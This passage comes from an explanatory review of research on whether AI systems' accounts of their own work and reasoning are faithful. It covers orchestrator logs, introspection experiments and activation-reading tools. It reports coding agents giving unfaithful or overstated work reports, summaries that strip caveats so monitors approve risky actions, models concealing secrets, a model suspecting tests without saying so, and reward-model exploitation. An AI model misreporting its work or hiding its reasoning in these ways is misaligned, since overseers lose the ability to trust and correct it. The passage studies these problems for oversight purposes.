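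Under the definition, later actions are adjusted after the correction, which can be read in two ways. Suppose one agent makes a fatal mistake at step 3 and another makes an unrelated fatal mistake at step 9. If the later steps only respond to the first correction, the second mistake still makes the run fail, so neither mistake is decisive. This is the same problem as the invoice with two faults. If the assessor instead makes all the later steps correct, fixing even a harmless slip at step 2 leads to success, so the failure is blamed on the slip. Sometimes no agent is at fault, and *Tracking State Footprints* describes two failures in which each agent acted correctly in isolation.

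The experts who labelled the runs read logs and judged what a correction would have changed. Later work has put more emphasis on making the correction and rerunning the system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states this requirement in its title. *ReplayRCA* (2026) lists several methods that do this, including REFLECT, which patches a suspected step and replays the run. *Causal Agent Replay* also estimates how steps interact, which is necessary when either of two mistakes alone would have caused the failure, though its developers validated it on synthetic cases.

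Benchmarks have changed as well. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, which scores both the agent and the step, and can also accept a step close to the right one. According to *ReplayRCA*, TraceElephant shows that attribution improves when the investigator has full execution traces and an environment that can reproduce the run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 multi-agent runs from another successor, Who&When Pro, and leaves out the single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them. The low scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, at least on single-agent runs.

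These benchmarks test outside investigators rather than the systems' own reports, but they give some idea of how hard it is to explain a failure. An orchestrator that explains one has to solve the same problem, often with only its sub-agents' closing messages to go on. Investigators did better with full traces, which suggests that access to the logs would help an orchestrator too.

### Checking an orchestrator's account against the logs

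Comparing an orchestrator's summary with its sub-agents' logs would be a more direct test. No published study appears to have done this systematically, though some come close. *Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) gave agents logging tools, compared the event logs they produced with a log of what had actually run, and found the agents' logs unreliable. An assessor should therefore record the boundaries with ordinary software rather than rely on the agents to do it.

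*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with the records of their work. Of 435 reports sampled from real conversations with developers, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Most of those 162 contained two or more.

The false claims often accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but it had added only four, for a total of 10. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved.

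In one of those cases, a user's audio program was silent, and a sub-agent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing in the records had isolated that component as the cause. The report relayed the sub-agent's idea correctly but left out the uncertainty.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) suggests that preserving the words of a caveat may not be enough to stop a monitor from approving risky actions. It studied pipelines in which a summariser passes on a claim, originally marked with its verification status, to a monitor that decides whether to approve an action. When the monitor received the marker directly, it approved at most 4% of risky actions. A better summariser preserved the wording in 98% of cases, compared with 59% for a weaker one, yet the approval rate stayed between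 42% and 48%. The summary often turned the claim into a confident main clause and moved the caveat to the end. The test was small, but it gives a reason not to score summaries by searching for words such as "unverified".

Automatic checking of work reports already works fairly well. When Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report with its records and asked for unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of those that human annotators had identified. With guidance based on common types of false claim, it found 86.98%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures exclude claims that the records couldn't settle, and they mostly concern what agents did and achieved, which an assessor can check in a log. Testing whether an orchestrator chose one sub-agent's advice for the reasons it gives calls for a swap test, in which the assessor reverses the advice, or removes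 the evidence behind it, and sees whether both the decision and the stated reasons change.

### Several threads and one account

Some systems run several lines of reasoning on the same question and give a single account. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trains a model to pause its main reasoning, start separate threads that have no access to one another, summarise their results and continue. The threads remain in the context along with the summary, so the final answer can depend on something in them that the summary leaves out. A test that alters only the summary would miss that influence.

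How a system merges its threads can matter as much as what they contain. *ParaThinker* (2025) got its best results by stopping all threads when the first one finished. The paper's explanation is that threads of equal length contribute equally, whereas a long one could dominate. If so, a thread's length can affect the answer, and a merged account is unlikely to mention it. *OPE* (2026) has a model read the work of several "thinkers" and instructs it not to simply follow the majority, and to rethink the problem if all of them are wrong. A final answer could therefore come from most of the threads, one of them, or the model that merged them.

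Suppose eight threads work on the triangle question, and the system takes a majority vote. Five threads calculate 30 cm, and three copy the planted total of 32. The published account gives the Pythagorean working and the answer 30. It correctly describes the five threads but omits the vote and the disagreement. If the assessor deletes any one of the five, 30 still wins by four to three, so removing one thread at a time would make it seem that none of them mattered. The assessor has to alter several threads together and check whether the account changes when the vote does.

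No published study appears to have tested whether merged accounts correctly describe how the threads combined. The test would be fairly easy to run, because the threads are text that the developer can edit.

### Summaries of hidden traces

If a company hides the reasoning trace and shows a summary written by another model, there is one more boundary to test, between the trace and the summary. The summary has no effect on the answer, so the assessor can test this boundary without involving the answering model. The assessor only needs to edit the trace, for example by adding a sentence that relies on a professor's opinion, and check whether the summary mentions the opinion.

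Losses at successive boundaries compound. In an invented example, a model's trace acknowledges a hint in 80% of the cases the hint influenced, and the summary keeps 60% of those acknowledgements. A reader of the summary then sees an acknowledgement in 48% of the influenced cases.

Compressing a reasoning trace into a final answer can remove nearly all acknowledgements, even when the same model writes both. Young found this for some models. A separate summariser may do better because its task is to describe the reasoning, not just answer the question. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) made a small comparison of summaries with their original traces. The summaries were much shorter but usually still showed when the model had stated its answer before deriving it.

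That is encouraging, because an answer that comes before its derivation is an important warning sign. But a summary can preserve the order of the reasoning and still omit the mention of a hint, which may be one sentence in a trace of thousands of words. Normally only the developer has both the trace and the summary, so outside assessors need the developer to run this test or give them access to the traces.

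## Testing whether a model can observe its own internal states

A log records what passes between modules, but many claims in a report concern what happened inside the reporting module. If the invoice assistant writes that it doubted the total before it called the calculator, an assessor can't tell from the log whether it did, but might compare the claim with the model's activations. Even if the two match, the model's claim may have been correct for reasons that won't hold next time.

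A model can describe itself correctly without observing its internal states. It can report that it is a transformer because it learned this from its training text. If a user has tricked it into writing something out of character, it can infer this from the conversation, as any reader could. Its explanations of its reasoning can come from the same sources, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 probably did. Before relying on such reports in unfamiliar cases, an assessor would want to know whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that someone who sees only its inputs and outputs lacks.

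### Four conditions

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for a report to show what he calls introspective awareness. Suppose a model is copying a sentence about the weather and says it is thinking about bread.

Suppose a model says it is thinking about bread. *Accuracy* requires that a representation of bread is active in the network. *Grounding* requires that the report depends on that representation, so that the model would say "volcanoes" if the representation were of volcanoes instead. *Internality* requires that the representation doesn't influence the report through the model's own writing. If the model has already mentioned loaves twice, it could have inferred the answer by rereading.

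The last condition, *metacognitive representation*, is harder to define. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to start, and the stimulation then leads it to say "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the network did not represent its own state before producing the word. Lindsey requires an internal representation of that state as "a thought about love", not just a representation of love.

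He looks for indirect evidence of such representations by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards the word "bread" doesn't by itself make it more likely to answer "yes", so a correct "yes" requires some further step.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, begins by finding the activation pattern for a concept. He prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", which leaves a vector that represents bread.

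In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model's network and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model reads this question and writes its reply, the program adds the vector to the activations at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is the original activation, *v* the concept vector and α the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so its words can't tell the model which kind of trial it is in.

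A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when he injected the concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way up the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, but even then, if half the trials contained an injection, roughly 87% of the claims of detection would be right.

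In one failed reply, the model was injected with "ocean" but denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it denied an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. That reply fails the internality condition because the model could infer the injection from the strange word it had written. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" claimed that there was a speck of dust.

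Lindsey ran several controls. Injection might make a model answer yes to any question, so he injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was no. The share of yes answers didn't rise. A model might also claim a detection as a way to bring up the concept, so he changed the prompt to invite the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then led to detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

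The result depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. A user who asks how a model reached an answer doesn't tell it what to look for.

Another of his experiments is closer to asking a model to explain a past answer. He inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's turns, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the bread vector into the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and give a reason for it. The text was identical, so the difference came from the model's earlier states, which remain available at later tokens through the key-value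 cache. This is good evidence that a model can use its past states when someone asks about a past output. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case, so its claim that it meant to say "bread" was false, even though it drew on a real internal signal.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test for privileged access without touching the activations, by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its response would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. They checked the answer by giving the model that sentence in a separate conversation. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the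 first model's behaviour, and compared the two on sets of questions that neither had seen in training.

| Model making the prediction | Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so more data didn't remove the advantage either. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%, although it hadn't been trained to answer questions about the new behaviour.

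Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves within a forward pass, working out what they would write and then reading off the second letter. No other model can do this simulation as well, so it would be a form of privileged access. But the model would be simulating its reasoning anew rather than observing something that already happened. The simulation could explain a past answer only if the model reasons the same way each time, and it would miss anything specific to the original occasion.

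The advantage disappeared in some cases that matter for reports. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting properties of their long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Models also had no clear advantage in predicting whether they would give up an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. This result is relevant to the hint test, which also examines whether outside pressure changes a model's answer.

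Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better merely because it resembles itself. They tested 21 open models without any extra training, including near-twins that differ only in the random numbers from which training began. For each pair of sentences, of which only one was grammatical, they measured the model's actual preference as

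$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to each sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If it could consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them more closely than they match its twin's.

The researchers found no such advantage. Stated and actual preferences correlated only weakly, never above 0.25. Once they accounted for how similar two models were, a model's stated preferences matched its own actual preferences no more closely than they matched another model's. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word, even in nonsense sentences where no choice is correct.

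The two studies are compatible. Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves before training, so the ability may have to be taught. A model might also be able to work out what short answer it would give without having access to the probability it assigns to a sentence. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models could behave differently.

A model can also appear to know its own state by inferring it from the text it has written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a further experiment by Song's group on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and a second model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged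 access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

### What simpler explanations can account for

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. Every output of a network depends on its hidden states, but judging whether a film review is positive, for example, isn't introspection. They also require second-order computation, in which the network represents something *about* its own representations. This is close to Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds some size would detect tampering well without representing its own states in this sense.

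Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model. They then show the model some of the sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that the labels were largely predictable from the words, so success may not require the model to read its own activations. Simple classifiers trained on the sentences' word representations, taken before the model's first layer had processed them, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B or better.

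The same was true of a study of whether a model would trust its memory or a false statement in the prompt. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", chose the right one of three categories 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

Singh and colleagues also created labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. This is weaker evidence, because a model might have access to meaningful states, such as those it can readily put into words, and still be unable to read an arbitrary combination of activations.

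In their other experiment, on concept injection, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had broadly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection here too. When the researchers offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both patterns are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

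They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and accept that a system could monitor its states without identifying their source. A prompt about an obsession with bread presumably does make bread prominent in the activations, so a model that reports an injected thought may be right about its state and wrong about the cause. That mistake is serious in a report of reasoning, which has to distinguish ideas supplied by the prompt from ideas the model worked out. These models failed at an easy version of this task.

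### Detecting that something changed, but not what

In Lindsey's experiment, a model succeeds if it both detects the injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

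The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial information about the concept, we would expect a model injected with "volcanoes" to sometimes guess "mountains" or "fire".

Three further experiments separated detection from naming. When the researchers inserted the concept word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, correct naming rose more than detection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, especially after injections in later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came as late as the 43rd word on average. Lederman and Mahowald conclude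 that the model detects a disturbance without identifying its content, and that continued injection later makes the right word more likely. Correct naming would then work like Lindsey's "love" example.

Lindsey also kept injecting throughout the reply. His 20% is therefore better evidence that Claude detects disturbances than that it knows what they contain.

On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, the model gets a genuine signal that something is unusual and invents an account of what it is, which they compare with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. They also found that injection can make a model agree with strange claims framed like the experiment. At many layers, Qwen was as ready to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and it said yes 16.3% of the time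 when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than it did either of these, so this bias does not explain the whole effect. But Lindsey's unrelated questions would not have revealed the bias.

### How the network produces a detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the detection of injections in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. The layers just after the injection contain a very large number of weaker features, called "evidence carriers". These respond to disturbances in different directions and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

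To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the top gates to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers forced the model to name a concept anyway, its accuracy fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms.

The base model, which had learned only to predict text, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published snapshots from each stage of training, the ability to tell whether there was an injection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Some of the training after text prediction also seems to hide this ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from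 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, so a model's denial that it observed anything is weak evidence that it was unable to.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that avoids both the bias towards answering yes and the need for another model to judge the replies. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with that word's label or "none". Only the first token of its answer counts, so it can't reread its own reply for clues.

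| Model | Right position, with an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over different kinds of label, and results varied widely between them. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama wrongly reported an injection in almost 87% of the trials without one. The scores are also higher than they would be for injections in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary test.

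A small set of attention heads in the middle layers controls whether the model reports an injection's position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When Zou and colleagues injected a concept vector at one word but redirected those later heads to another, the models most often reported the second word. Neither injecting random vectors of the same size nor putting the concept word in the text without an injection helped the models find the position.

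Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count a model as introspecting if it detects a change in its own activations, provided the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into a word. This is reasonable under Lindsey's definition, but it doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' requirement of second-order computation. The gates in Gemma 3 27B could be a more elaborate version of the program that responds when an activation is too large. The circuits show that detection is real and internal, but also make it look rather specialised.

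### Information a model has but doesn't report

A model's activations can also contain a clear trace of an intervention that the model fails to report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs, the chance that a model's score for "something changed" was higher after a real intervention than after a sham one was 50.07%, where 50% is guessing. A linear probe could still detect the intervention from the activations, with an accuracy of 95.8% in one model and 75.0% in another.

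Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer after a real intervention. Its confidence was lower in a case with a real intervention than in one without 64.7% of the time. Some information about the intervention evidently affected the model's confidence, but it didn't change the answer a user would read.

These models are about the same size as those Zou and colleagues studied, so size can't explain the different results. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best for each model, and their prompt allowed only eleven answers. Ferrara tested more kinds of intervention, including changes to single attention heads. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar failure with a planted "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that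 training, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap between the information in a model's activations and what the model reports over the course of training. They injected a vector four times as large as a typical activation into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. They also used a probe to predict the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

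| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, so early in training the model held almost perfect information about the location and reported none of it. The finished base model reported it well without any later training. (Gemma's base model failed at detection, but it had to say whether there was an injection, not where.)

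The result for the untrained network is the most revealing, because a probe could find the altered sentence more often than chance even though the weights were random. In a separate test of untrained networks with stronger injections, Rubin and colleagues could still recover some of this information 256 tokens later. Attention carries traces of a large disturbance forward regardless of what the network has learned. A model that names the right sentence may therefore have learned only to read such a trace, which doesn't require a general ability to inspect its own computation. The finished model's accuracy also depended on the injection layer, falling to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

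Finding an intermediate result with a probe shows that the information was present in the model, but the model may still have been unable to report it.

### From a planted concept to a chain of reasoning

A model could detect every injected concept and still describe its own arithmetic wrongly. Detecting an injection takes a single judgement about a large disturbance from outside, whereas reporting a chain of reasoning faithfully requires the model to identify which of its own ordinary states mattered and how they combined. A circuit that responds to abnormal states would have nothing to detect when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in its usual way, because nothing abnormal happens.

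The experiments show that a model's statements about its states can do more than repeat its training text. Some of these statements depend on internal states, and the experiment with the misplaced "bread" suggests that this includes states from earlier in the conversation. But that experiment only concerned whether the model had intended one word. A model was no better than an outsider at predicting whether a user's challenge would change the model's answer.

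Modular systems add the question of which module a state came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends concept injection to vision-language models. It varies the picture independently of the injection to test whether a model reports an injected concept as something it saw. An invoice assistant that made this mistake could say a figure came from the photograph when the language model had supplied it.

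An assessor could test more directly whether a model has access to its own reasoning by adapting the Dallas experiment. The assessor asks the model whether the state that contains Dallas is larger than Ohio and, while it answers, replaces the representation of Texas in its activations with that of California. Both states are larger than Ohio, so the answer doesn't reveal the swap. The assessor then stops the intervention and asks which state the model compared with Ohio. An observer who had read only the conversation would answer Texas, and so would a model that reconstructed its reasoning from the question. A model that could read its stored states might answer California.

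The intervention has to stop before the second question. Otherwise, it could push the model towards the word "California", just as continued injection pushed Qwen towards the right concept. The assessor would also need to confirm that the swap affected the comparison, by using the same swap on questions where it should change the answer. A model that passed would have shown access to only one intermediate step. To test whether it could report how several steps combined, the assessor would have to alter two or more steps, separately and together, and check whether the explanation changed each time.

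## Using a second model to describe internal states

A network can contain a clear trace of a state that the model never reports. Instead of asking the model, an assessor can copy its activations and give them to an activation reader, a second model that describes them in words. The first model then doesn't have to cooperate or be honest.

The activation reader becomes the reporting module, so its reports also depend on what information it receives. In most designs it receives activations from one layer, often for a single token, without the prompt or the answer. It usually starts as a copy of the model under study, so it can use that model's general knowledge to write a plausible description of a vector it can't decode.

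### Training a reader to answer questions

LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a reader on questions with known answers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The activation comes from a model that has read a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Because the researchers know the instruction, they know the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone. For an activation *h*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a*, training reduces

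$$-\log p(a \mid q, h)$$

which is large when the reader gives the correct answer a low probability.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training data to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The prediction task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text.

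Researchers tested activation oracles, which are models that read another model's activations, on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, so it couldn't have learned the words in training. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. The best oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four tasks. One strong competing method on the secret-keeping tasks used no activations. It started the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish the sentence.

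Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked an oracle about that person's favourite food and similar facts. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts weren't in the text, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. But most answers were wrong, and because an oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, its wrong answers can look like its right ones.

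### Rebuilding the activation from a description

An oracle is most useful to an assessor who already knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions. Their system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser *V* receives an activation and writes a short description. A reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

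$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This objective does not require the text to be readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty during later training kept the verbaliser's output close to the style of these summaries.

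The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be from guessing the average. The description must therefore carry a good deal of information about the activation, but that doesn't mean that 70% of its claims are true.

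The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. In one test, researchers required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that figure, and an attribution graph supported this account. An assessor could use a reader in the same way to investigate why the invoice assistant ignored its calculator.

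Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked cleanly only about half the time.

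They then looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took the second model's descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate rose when they pushed the activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. The rate is useful for comparisons but not as an absolute measure. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

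In a final experiment, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers. Using an autoencoder, the agent could find this root cause without access to the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from the documents describing those flaws. This weakens the evidence that the information came from the activations, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find the problem.

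The method generates roughly 500 tokens of description for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An assessor may be able to reuse an autoencoder, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that one trained for a model also works on lightly retrained versions of that model, with little loss in variance explained.

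### The objection that descriptions identify without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right state, not whether it explains that state. They imagine a description with one clause about the state responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and another about the model choosing to break bad news gently. The first clause may contain all the information the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words move the rebuilt vector.

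In their other example, again about Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model reached that answer. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from either phrase, the two would score equally.

In the original study, deleting true claims from the descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to favour the method. But deleting false claims related to the topic also hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if the score rewards closeness to the topic rather than truth. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

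Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. If σ stands for the swap, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

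The rebuilt activations and the score are the same as before, but a person would now read the opposite of what the verbaliser used to write. The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders do this, and the initial training on plain English makes it less likely. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder off with implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one.

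No one appears to have published a direct reply to Šekrst and Geld, but the editing experiments provide the best available answer. In one, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction, it gave odd numbers much more often. The words about what the model expected therefore affected both the reconstruction and the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but say it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. They make a similar point about the evaluation results, where a state that merely registered how artificial a prompt looked would respond to the same manipulations.

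Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but their objection matters less for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less careful, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will take a description as testimony. They also object that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden aims, which are what people most want the tool to detect.

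As a remedy, they propose reporting the clauses that identify a state separately from those that explain it, and marking an explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They would require more testing when a mistake could do more harm. An assessor could edit an explanatory clause and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If the activation doesn't change, the score gives that clause no support. If it does, the assessor can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

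### Whether descriptions reveal causes

Studies of what causes a model's behaviour largely support the objection. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

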